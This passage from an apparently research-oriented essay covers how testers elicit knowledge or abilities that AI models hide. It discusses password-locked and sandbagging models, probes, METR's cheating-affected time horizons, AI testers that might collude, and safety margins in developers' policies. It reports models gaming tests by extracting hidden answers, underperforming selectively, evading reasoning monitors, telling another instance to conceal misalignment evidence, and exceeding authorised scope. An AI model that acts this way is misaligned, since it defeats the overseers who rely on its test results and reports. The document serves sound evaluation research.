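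Testers can start by fine-tuning the model on some groups of facts and testing it on the others, as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned facts. They can then do the same with a comparable model known never to have encountered the topic. This control measures how much a model gains from practice with the format, better guessing or leaks between the groups.

Suppose the transit planner predicts its judges' choices 52% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, on groups of questions it hasn't seen. The comparison model goes from 52% to 61%, so an ignorant model would achieve half of the planner's 18-point gain. With 400 questions for each model, chance would produce a final gap of at least 9 points less than 1% of the time, so the planner probably knew something already. If both models had reached 70%, the planner's gain would not have been evidence that it knew anything before training.

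The comparison is fair only if both models learn equally fast. A smaller or less capable comparison model would gain less from the same training, and the difference would look like hidden knowledge in the tested model. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text come close to what testers need for a narrow topic such as biological threats. A comparison model that lacks knowledge of people is much harder to find, because any model trained on human writing has encountered the topic. Testers would need a model trained without human data, and they would have to show that it lacks this knowledge, which is the kind of claim they are trying to check in the first place.

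Another way to avoid teaching the model the facts being tested is to train it on something unrelated. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned censored models on examples of general honesty that had nothing to do with the censored subjects. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share of facts recovered over ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of those facts, so the model must have had them already. They also repeated some experiments with training examples written by the censored models. These generally worked better than examples from Western models, which makes it hard to argue that the facts came from a Western model.

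Poor demonstrations can serve a similar purpose. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers, performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than the ones the locked models were already giving, so they are very unlikely to have taught the missing skill.

### Reading internal values

A model that uses a secret has to represent it somewhere. Cywiński and colleagues looked for it with a *logit lens*, which shows the words a model would predict from a point partway through its computation, and with *sparse autoencoders*, which break its internal values down into features that people can try to interpret. Both helped the auditor, but less than prefilling did in the cases where prefilling worked well.

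The readings were more useful when the model was doing something that depended on the secret, such as giving a hint, than when it was asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, which leaves nothing to read. The transit planner's testers should therefore look inside it while it designs a network for particular judges, not only while it answers questions about those judges.

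Cywiński and colleagues also took the same readings from the original models, which had never learned the secrets. These readings didn't help the auditor, except with some encoded instructions that the original model could already decode. Without this check, it would be unclear whether the auditor's success came from the readings or from its own guesses about ambiguous words.

In the auditing game, the blue team used probes trained to distinguish a model pretending to be honest from one pretending to be dishonest. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks and were arguably the best evidence the team had before it could use training. But the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. Oak and one harmless model both used double negatives, which set off false alarms, and the team had no good way to correct for these.

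The team had a useful test for broken probes, which was to tell each model to underperform on purpose and check whether the probe readings rose as the scores fell. The readings for Oak didn't rise, so the team disregarded those probes and didn't treat a low reading as a sign of honesty.

Another method adds random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt whatever suppresses the ability. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times where it wasn't. The two ranges overlapped too much for the method to reliably distinguish sandbagging from its absence.

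Some methods compare a model's internal values when it answers well with those when it holds back, but a tester who could make it answer well on request wouldn't need the method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids this problem by prefilling the answer, which partly restores the hidden ability, and treating the result as a substitute for honest behaviour. The comparison depends on prefilling having some effect, because the two sets of values may look the same if the model withholds its knowledge from prefilled answers too.

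### Asking another team to repeat the work

The blue team had three or four capable people and a generous set of methods. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, and classified one of the five models correctly. It concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment and gave each harmless model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated these probabilities somewhat because the rules required high confidence to win.

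In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could use fine-tuning. Its estimate for Cedar rose from 25% to 96%, and it cleared one harmless model, but it no longer classified Oak correctly. It ended with two of the five models classified correctly, which is worse than guessing. Training on a single demonstration of the right task would have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time to set it up.

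A second team might have started with that task or had different expectations. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team still found Yew's behaviour suspicious and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, partly because the team expected the suspect models to be more capable than the trusted one.

Repetition works best if the teams don't share their results until both have finished. If the second team gets a higher score, the first team's best effort wasn't the model's limit. When the knowledge consists of separate facts, the overlap between the teams also gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team recovers 20 facts, the other recovers 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's facts, so if their methods were independent, it has probably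 found about two-thirds of all the facts. That would make about 30 in total, of which the teams together have found 25.

The estimate will be too low if some facts are hard for everybody, because the overlap then comes mostly from the easy ones. If the teams share a blind spot, their two lists could match perfectly and still leave out the knowledge that matters. Teams that use the same prompts, software and marking program are especially likely to agree for this reason.

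After the game, Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. Training on one correct demonstration had recovered every hidden ability, but it was still hard to tell which models were hiding something. The advice is sensible for a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since an overestimate does little harm. It would be less helpful to the developer of a blind design. If training teaches the system about people, the test can no longer confirm that it was ignorant beforehand, and the trained copy isn't the system the developer wants to use.

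### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that people hid the knowledge, and knowledge that a model conceals or buries for other reasons may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models could follow a simple rule about a password, whereas a natural failure might depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the strong ability shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, they found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

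The difference can also distort tests of whether a model has lost knowledge. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more effective on facts that researchers added in a late round of fine-tuning than on facts from the original training. Someone who tested an unlearning method only on added facts could conclude that it removes knowledge even if it fails to remove most of what a model knows.

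Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the secrets planted in many earlier models were too easy to elicit for success to prove much, and they offer a more resistant model as a harder test. They also warn that if the planting damages the knowledge itself, a good method will fail and be wrongly judged ineffective, so experimenters need separate evidence that the knowledge is still there.

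Varying the planted models weakens the objection. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 planted models, built from three base models with four kinds of lock. A method that succeeds on all four kinds is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. The test would be stronger still if the builders withheld some kinds of lock until the testers had settled on a method.

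The censored models provide a check from outside the laboratory, and the results are mixed. Examples, fine-tuning and some forms of prefilling worked on them, and examples also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Cywiński and colleagues found that letting the model write the user's next message worked well in two of their three settings, where the model revealed secrets that it wouldn't reveal as the assistant. But Casademunt and colleagues found that this made the censored models' answers less honest than simply asking did. A team that had chosen its methods from the planted secrets alone could easily have relied on it. No method recovered all the facts or eliminated false answers.

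Even the censored models are only partly natural, because their developers trained them to suppress the information. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones that the models always refused, partly because the researchers expected refusals to be easy to remove. The results are therefore weaker evidence about questions that a model never answers truthfully.

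The transit planner's knowledge of its judges would differ from all these cases because nobody would have planted it or trained the planner to suppress it. It might also be a design habit that the planner never puts into words. The nearest planted example is the model that adapts its advice to the user's gender, but its creators knew which habit to look for and that one word could describe it. To test elicitation on the planner, the testers would have to plant new habits, for instance by fine-tuning copies to favour the tastes of invented judges, and then see whether a team that didn't know those tastes could discover them. Success on many such copies would justify a lower estimate of *q*, the chance of a shared blind spot.

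## What changes when the system is more capable than its testers

There is good reason to expect elicitation to work on a model that is hiding something. Redwood Research points out that such a model has to follow reasoning like "this is a test, so I should do badly". Training that rewards good answers can raise the score just by removing that reasoning. A few examples should also be enough to teach the model not to hold back, since that is a very simple rule. This may be why a single demonstration unlocked so many of the planted models.

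The explanation works only if holding back reduces the model's reward during training and the training can remove whatever it penalises. Either condition can fail once a system is more capable than its testers. Redwood Research worries less about elaborate sabotage of the training than about what it calls "boring" failures, most of which need no hostile intent.

### Performance that people can't demonstrate or grade

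Fine-tuning on demonstrations rewards a model for matching the people who wrote them. Suppose the specialists who write demonstrations for the transit planner predict its judges' choices correctly 65% of the time, while the planner could reach 90%. Training penalizes the planner's better predictions wherever they differ from the specialists'. The planner learns to predict like a specialist, and the testers measure about 65% accuracy. Greenblatt and colleagues found a milder form of this effect when training on a weaker model's demonstrations left their locked models well below their hidden level.

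Testers can put their effort into fewer, better demonstrations, but a hundred demonstrations that each take an expert a week would still take one expert about two years. Redwood Research warns that if developers can produce only a handful, the model may have too little to learn from in training.

Grading the system's answers avoids the need for demonstrations, but it works only if the graders can tell good answers from merely convincing ones. If they can't, Redwood Research expects training to teach the model to exploit their mistakes. This would do additional harm in a human-blind design, because the system would learn about people by learning what its graders overlook, and the elicitation would create some of the knowledge it was supposed to look for.

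The problem is much smaller when testers can check answers against real outcomes. The planner's testers can train it on the judges' actual decisions instead of the specialists' guesses, and they can count its correct predictions without being good at predicting judges themselves. A hacking test has the same advantage, since testers can see whether the model got in. UK AISI spent five months building one called Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per run.

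The testers easily recognised success, but they had badly misjudged how hard the test was. All twelve attempts succeeded, so the test could not measure any greater capability, and AISI describes the results as the models' minimum capabilities.

### Strategies that no person would try

Even with a perfect grader, testers may steer a model towards methods that suit people. Redwood Research gives the example of hiding messages in ordinary text. A model may be much better at some ways of doing this than others, and people may not be able to guess which. If testers ask for the methods they know, the model can fail at all of them and still have another that works.

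Reinforcement learning can search for such methods, but the number of possible strategies is sometimes too large to cover.

A tester can also specify the goal and leave the route open. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes Zero Energy as a network with no intentionally planted route to compromise. AISI's earlier tests each contained a deliberate weakness, so they measured whether a model could find a flaw the designers had planted. In Zero Energy the models had to find their own way in, and AISI took the novelty of what they did as a sign that the models could do more than it had observed.

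A test of a human-blind system could use the same approach. The testers would reward the transit planner for winning the judges' approval with bad designs, without suggesting how, and then count the bad designs that passed. They would need a separate way to identify the bad designs, which they could get by simulating traffic in an invented city.

### Abilities that training did not create

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability only if it can act on the process that produces that ability. Redwood Research imagines a model that learns while it works by updating an internal memory instead of its weights. The model's developers train it on tasks that last a few days, and its skill at learning on the job then carries over to month-long tasks, which it was never trained on.

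If the model does badly on month-long tasks, the testers may be unable to improve its performance through training. The training method has to trace an error at the end of a task back through every earlier step, and such methods often fail over long sequences. For example, if the training signal weakened by 1% at each step, only about 0.004% of it would remain after 1,000 steps. The testers would see that training didn't raise the score, and they might conclude that the model had no hidden ability.

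An honest model would show the ability if the testers let it work for a month, but a three-day test could miss it. A model that was holding back could keep doing so however long the test ran, and the testers would lack the usual remedy.

### Planted tests stop at the level people have already seen

Researchers can hide an ability in a model only if they first have a model that displays it. A planted-knowledge test can therefore show that elicitation recovers performance only up to a level somebody has already observed. The transit planner's testers can plant a taste for wide boulevards and check whether another team finds it, but they can't plant a way of reading people that no person has thought of. Even if the other team found every planted taste, that would be little evidence that it could find this kind of knowledge.

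A capable system might also underperform when developers test their elicitation method. Suppose they want to know whether a model could resist the training they use for elicitation. They ask it to resist as hard as it can, and it fails. This result is reassuring only if the model was really trying, and to establish that, the developers need a reliable way to elicit its ability to resist elicitation. Redwood Research calls this a recursive problem.

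The problem may not be hopeless. If varied planted models all lose their reluctance quickly, as the argument about simple rules predicts, that result supports the argument, and it matters less how closely planted cases resemble natural ones. A model would also probably need very advanced abilities to interfere with its own training, and developers might disrupt that interference by adding noise to the model or training only parts of it.

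### What would remain in an honest system

Suppose the system has no wish to hide anything and tries its best on every test. Most of the difficulties are still there.

| Difficulty | In a system that tries its best |
|---|---|
| People can't demonstrate or grade its best work | Remains wherever the outcome gives no independent check |
| Testers don't think of its best strategy | Remains, though the system may find or suggest the strategy itself |
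| Fine-tuning can't reach an untrained ability | Remains if the test is shorter than the deployment |
| Planted tests stop at a known level | Remains |
| The system underperforms on the test of the test | Disappears |

Asking an honest system what it knows would help with the second row only if the system could describe its own abilities, which a self-blind system is assumed to be unable to do.

A deceptive model can underperform selectively. If it sabotages one training task in a thousand, its average score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so training puts little pressure on it to stop, even if the whole risk comes from that task. It can also avoid trying promising strategies, so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research thinks developers can often counter this by proposing a strategy themselves and checking that the model carries it out, which again requires people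 who can think of the strategy.

Selective underperformance is risky for the model, though. Failures on only a few important tasks stand out against its other abilities, while failures on many tasks make its developers more likely to notice the habit and train it away. For example, a system that hid its research ability in general would have to withstand a large engineering effort to make it better at research.

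Testers can tell that a model is scoring below its ability only if they know roughly what score to expect. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished. Because honest performance can jump this much between models, an unexpectedly low score is weak evidence of sandbagging. The jump itself also doesn't prove that earlier models were hiding anything.

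### Evaluation awareness

A model has to recognise tests to hold back only on them. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without putting it into words. If he is right, counts of visible signs underestimate how often models recognize that they are being tested.

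How much this awareness weakens the evidence from failed attempts depends on which tests the planner recognises. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of revealing the planner's knowledge, and the planner recognises a random fifth of the attempts as tests and holds back on those. The chance per attempt falls to 8%. Starting from even odds, fifty failures then leave a 1.5% chance that the planner has the knowledge, instead of 0.5%. But if the planner recognises a test whenever a question concerns its judges, it holds back on every attempt that could reveal the knowledge. Those attempts then share a blind spot, even if they make up only a fifth of all the planner's tests.

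A model that knows it is being tested may not hold back, and nobody has settled whether GPT-6.2 Astra holds back. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored slightly lower than the previous model on tests for the company's High risk level and slightly better overall on tests for the more serious Critical level. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains in some places and losses in others. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognized an evaluation and did worse, whether or not it chose to. That is possible, but biology tests can also disagree because they measure different skills. The disagreement is better evidence that one set of scores can mislead than that the model was sandbagging.

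### Three answers for one model

A model can spoil a measurement by cheating as well as by holding back. The nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that the result depended on how it treated *cheating*, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

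| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if testers count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 60% if they leave out the five tasks. Cheating on the longest tasks has the largest effect, because those tasks determine where the horizon lies. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks.

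If OpenAI had claimed that the model couldn't complete 50-hour tasks half the time, the results would have supported the claim under the standard scoring rule, refuted it under the most generous rule, and left it open under the third. None of these rules establishes what the model could have done. A run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task properly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success overstates its skill at the task, but may be the right choice if the danger is that the model finds loopholes.

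METR didn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the leading systems, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Using this outside evidence was reasonable, but much of it came from the developer. OpenAI also had the right to review the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

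METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since a company that catches and reports overt cheating would probably also catch more serious misbehaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could mean that the model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and METR thinks outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

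#### Measuring with a human ruler

Time horizons have another weakness at high levels of ability. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, but no human attempt succeeded on some tasks, so their times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. If METR's human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model rated at ten hours might be as low as four hours or as high as 23. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

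To support a restriction claim, which says that a system is below some level, a developer needs to know that system's level. An estimate of how fast its successors will improve is steadier but less useful here, because it doesn't establish that level.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on this work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and wrote that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

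### Can AI systems do the testing?

If the system is too capable for people to test well, its developers could use another system that can test it. This approach has an advantage because proving that a system knows something is different from proving that it doesn't.

Testers can prove that a system knows something by getting it to display that knowledge. Suppose a system predicts people accurately only when its input contains a particular 64-bit number. Finding that number by trial could take centuries, but anyone who has it can convince a sceptic with a few queries, and the sceptic doesn't need to know how it was found or be as clever as the finder. Proving that no such number exists would require trying every 64-bit number or finding a shortcut in the system's structure.

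Developers can use this difference by rewarding a rival system for finding the forbidden knowledge:

1. The testers write down the restriction claim, with its class of procedures, budget and threshold.
2. They give the rival access to the system and promise a reward for any permitted procedure that reaches the threshold.
3. If the rival submits one, they run it again on fresh questions. They also run it on a comparison model without the knowledge, in case the rival slipped the answers into the prompt.
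4. If the rival finds nothing, they estimate how likely it was to miss the knowledge, using its record on planted cases.

The side whose claim people can check gets the reward. A false alarm fails at step 3, and a real finding ends the dispute. The rival can also try strategies that no person would think of and notice patterns in the answers that people would miss.

However, a finding counts only if people can verify it, so the rival cannot prove that the system knows what an official privately thinks. A rival that searches the system for a model of human minds will also need a good model of them itself. The developers of a human-blind system would therefore have to build and run the kind of system they were trying to avoid, at least for testing.

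#### What a silent rival proves

If the rival finds nothing, the planner may still have the knowledge, and the strength of the evidence depends on the rival's ability and honesty. Suppose the testers initially see a 50% chance that the planner knows its judges, and an honest rival would find this knowledge 90% of the time if the planner had it. If the rival finds nothing, the chance that the planner has the knowledge drops to about 9%.

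Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the rival is *colluding* with the system and would stay silent about anything it found. The chance of a miss rises from 10% to 28%, and if the rival reports nothing, there is still a 22% chance that the planner has the knowledge. Adding more copies of the same rival won't push this below about 17% if they would all collude together. Any gap in knowledge that the rival shares with the planner's testers would limit the test in the same way.

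The developers can make collusion less likely by using rivals from different companies, preventing contact between them and rewarding only the one that reports a finding. They can also mix the real system with copies that contain planted knowledge, so that a rival has to guess which findings it can safely withhold. A sufficiently capable rival might still tell the real system from the copies.

Current models give some reason to take collusion between copies seriously. OpenAI disclosed to METR incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. These attempts were discovered, and they don't show that two systems could keep a secret through a long audit, but they make it unsafe to assume that copies of one model will report on each other.

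#### How AI testers have performed so far

AI systems already help with testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, and it expected the approach to need considerable work as models improve. The AI review depends on what a model writes while it reasons, so GPT-6.2 Astra's greater skill at evading such monitors in some tests directly threatens it.

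METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model, the agent, worked on a software task while another, the monitor, reviewed its actions for signs that it was pursuing a second task. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. An AI tester that does well against today's models may therefore do worse against a more capable system, and developers will usually have no trusted system as capable as the newest one.

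AI systems can also build the test itself. AISI used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate the whole scenario. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of similar behaviour that OpenAI had designed gave the opposite ranking. It measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rate as 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

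The two tests used different scenarios, and both measured what a model tends to do rather than what it knows. But a developer who had seen only the 0% result could easily have concluded that the behaviour was gone. The AI-simulated test detected the behaviour, which supports using AI testers, although people still chose what to look for.

AI testers may be weakest at choosing what to look for. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rival AI with a precise claim to refute has an easier job, because it can check whether it has succeeded. But it would help developers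 much less if they haven't yet thought of the kind of knowledge they should worry about.

These low scores also come from failed attempts at elicitation. Better prompting or training might get useful evaluations from the same models, and METR's staff could have overlooked a good design that didn't resemble their own.

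## Setting a conservative margin

After a round of elicitation produces a score, the developers have to decide whether to use the system. Under the pragmatic standard, they assume that the test missed some of the system's capabilities and that people will get more out of it later, so they raise the score to allow for both. If the raised score is still below the danger level, they accept the restriction claim until the next test.

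Suppose a chemistry model is too dangerous to sell if it can supply workable routes for at least 50 of 200 restricted compounds. Its testers elicit routes for 20. In its worst planted-knowledge test, the same team recovered 60% of what other people had hidden, so the model may be able to supply about 33 routes (20/0.6). The developers expect better prompts and tools to add 30% before the next test, which raises the estimate to 43. That is still below 50, so the claim passes.

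If the worst planted test had recovered only 40%, the corrected score would be 50, and the later gains would raise it to 65. The claim would then fail, even though the model and its measured score would be the same.

In general, let *m* be the measured score, *r* the lowest recovery rate in the planted tests, *g* the expected gain before the next test and *D* the danger level. The claim passes if

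(*m* / *r*)(1 + *g*) < *D*.

| Lowest recovery rate | Corrected score | With later gains of 30% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 26 | Passes |
| 60% | 33 | 43 | Passes |
| 52% | 38 | 50 | Borderline |
| 40% | 50 | 65 | Fails |

The calculation is conservative mainly because it uses the lowest recovery rate. If the team recovered 80% on average, using that rate would give an estimate of only 25, or 32.5 after allowing for later gains. Even the lowest rate may be too high for the real model. If a team has worked on 20 planted models and the real one is like them, it still has a one in 21 chance of being harder than all of them. The real model may also hide its knowledge in a way that none of the planted ones did.

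The recovery rate applies only to the part of a score that comes from knowledge, so testers should subtract the points a model would get by guessing before they divide. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives about 25%. If the chemistry model scored 40% on such a test, dividing the whole score by 0.6 would give 67%. Subtracting 25 points first leaves 15, which becomes 25 when divided by 0.6. Adding back the 25 points from guessing gives a corrected score of 50%.

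The expected gain also depends on the testing schedule. If the gain is 30% over six months and growth continues at that rate, the chemistry model reaches the danger level after about nine months, so a claim that passed in January would lapse in October. If the developers skipped the July test, the estimate for the following January would be 56.

### When the score is zero

The developers of a blind design hope for a score of zero, which this formula can't correct. Zero divided by 60% is still zero, and so is zero increased by 30%. The estimate would be zero even if the worst planted test had recovered only 1% of the knowledge. Scaling up a score works when a test finds a roughly constant share of what the system knows. It fails if a shared blind spot hides everything, because the score is then zero however much the system knows.

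The margin therefore has to include an amount of undetected knowledge, *u*, that the developers add:

(*m* / *r* + *u*)(1 + *g*) < *D*.

With a measured score of zero and the other numbers unchanged, the claim passes only if *u* is below about 38 routes. The developers need a reason to choose one value of *u* over another.

When a laboratory finds no lead in a water sample, it reports only that the amount is below its detection limit, the smallest amount its method reliably finds. Testers can measure a similar limit for elicitation by planting different amounts of knowledge in copies of a model. Suppose they receive copies of the chemistry model with hidden routes for 5, 10, 20 or 40 compounds. They find nothing in the copies with 5 or 10, but always find something in the others. A score of zero then suggests that the model knows fewer than 20 routes, so they can set *u* at 20. The estimate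 is 26, and the claim passes.

That limit applies only to knowledge stored in the ways the planted tests covered. To allow for knowledge stored in other ways, the developers have to start from the design and ask how much forbidden knowledge the system could contain and still be safe.

The transit planner's developers could find out by training some copies of the planner to predict the judges' decisions correctly 70% of the time and others 80% of the time. They would then reward the copies for winning approval and count how many of their bad designs pass. Suppose again that half of all designs are good and that every good design looks good to the judges. If at most 25% of bad designs pass, an approved design has at least an 80% chance of being good.

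Suppose the copies whose predictions are right 70% of the time get 20% of their bad designs approved, and those that are right 80% of the time get 40% approved. An approved design then has an 83% chance of being good with the 70% copies and a 71% chance with the 80% copies. If the developers need at least an 80% chance, they can tolerate a hidden model of the judges that is right 70% of the time. They then have to argue only that the planner isn't hiding a better model, not that it knows nothing about the judges.

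The result depends on the copies using their knowledge at least as well as the real planner would. If the planner can exploit the judges in a way the copies never found, more of its bad designs will pass.

Some designs allow no margin. If one judge has the casting vote, and the audit fails as soon as the planner knows which one, no amount of that knowledge is harmless. At the other extreme, a design that stays safe even when the planner can predict its judges perfectly doesn't need the restriction claim.

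### The margins that developers have used

AI companies have had to choose margins for real models, mostly to prevent misuse. Anthropic (2023) set numerical margins in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet set a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

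Anthropic measured the margin in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. It aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern. It would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A model that just avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern.

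The policy also set an elicitation budget. A model counted as having a dangerous ability if further training and better tools could bring it out for less than 1% of the total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million.

A new elicitation technique could erase the sixfold buffer. UK AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Even a technique at the bottom of that range would use up most of the buffer for a model that had just set off the warning. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a deployed model, it planned to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

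Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% budget in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, explains in the changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Developers who test more often can allow for less growth between tests, but they may recover less of what the model knows each time.

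Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) relied on judgement instead of a fixed factor. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It left headroom in case customers fine-tuned the model or somebody stole it in the months after the test, and it informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic said these effects were very difficult to estimate. The condition also excludes surprising advances, the case in which a margin is most likely to be too small.

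Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, moved further from fixed numbers. Anthropic now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about risk rather than list the safeguards for each future level. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds a discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

The new version also changed what Anthropic promises to do when a model is too close to danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as having a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that the world may become less safe if one company pauses while less careful ones continue. That may be true, but a margin protects people only if the developer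 acts when a model enters it.

Google DeepMind (2024) sets an alert threshold below each *Critical Capability Level*, the level at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next test. The company runs *early warning evaluations* often enough to get notice before a model reaches a critical level. If progress speeds up, it can test more often or adjust the threshold.

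According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and that its safeguards remained active. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying safeguards before models reach a critical level. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added *Tracked Capability Levels* in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical.

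### When nobody can tell whether the model is over the line

If the planted tests don't show whether a team recovers 40% or 60% of a model's knowledge, the estimate for the chemistry model could be 65 or 43. More testing may settle this, but the developers have to act in the meantime.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed the threshold whenever it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic recognised that it might treat models this way for a long time without anyone having shown that they were close to the threshold. The rule requires evidence that a model is safe, so an inconclusive test leads to stronger safeguards.

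Anthropic (2026) reports in a post on version 3.0 that tests were often inconclusive. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company was substantially unsure whether they had passed them, so it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution. In biology, the models came to pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic could then no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

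OpenAI has taken similar precautions with cybersecurity, where its ratings include High and the more serious Critical. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On August 7, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. By then, the tighter restrictions had been in place for more than three weeks.

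Precaution is harder to apply to a blind design. Anthropic and OpenAI could assume that a model had a dangerous ability and restrict who used it, filter its answers or protect it better against theft. If the transit planner's developers assume that the planner has a model of its judges, they also have to assume that their independent audit has failed. They then need another safeguard that works even if the planner has such a model, such as a traffic simulation that it can't influence. Without one, the cautious choice is not to use the design.

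### Inability arguments in safety cases

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An *inability* case is an argument that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. A *red-teamed* case is an argument that the safeguards stop people from using that ability, even if the system has it.

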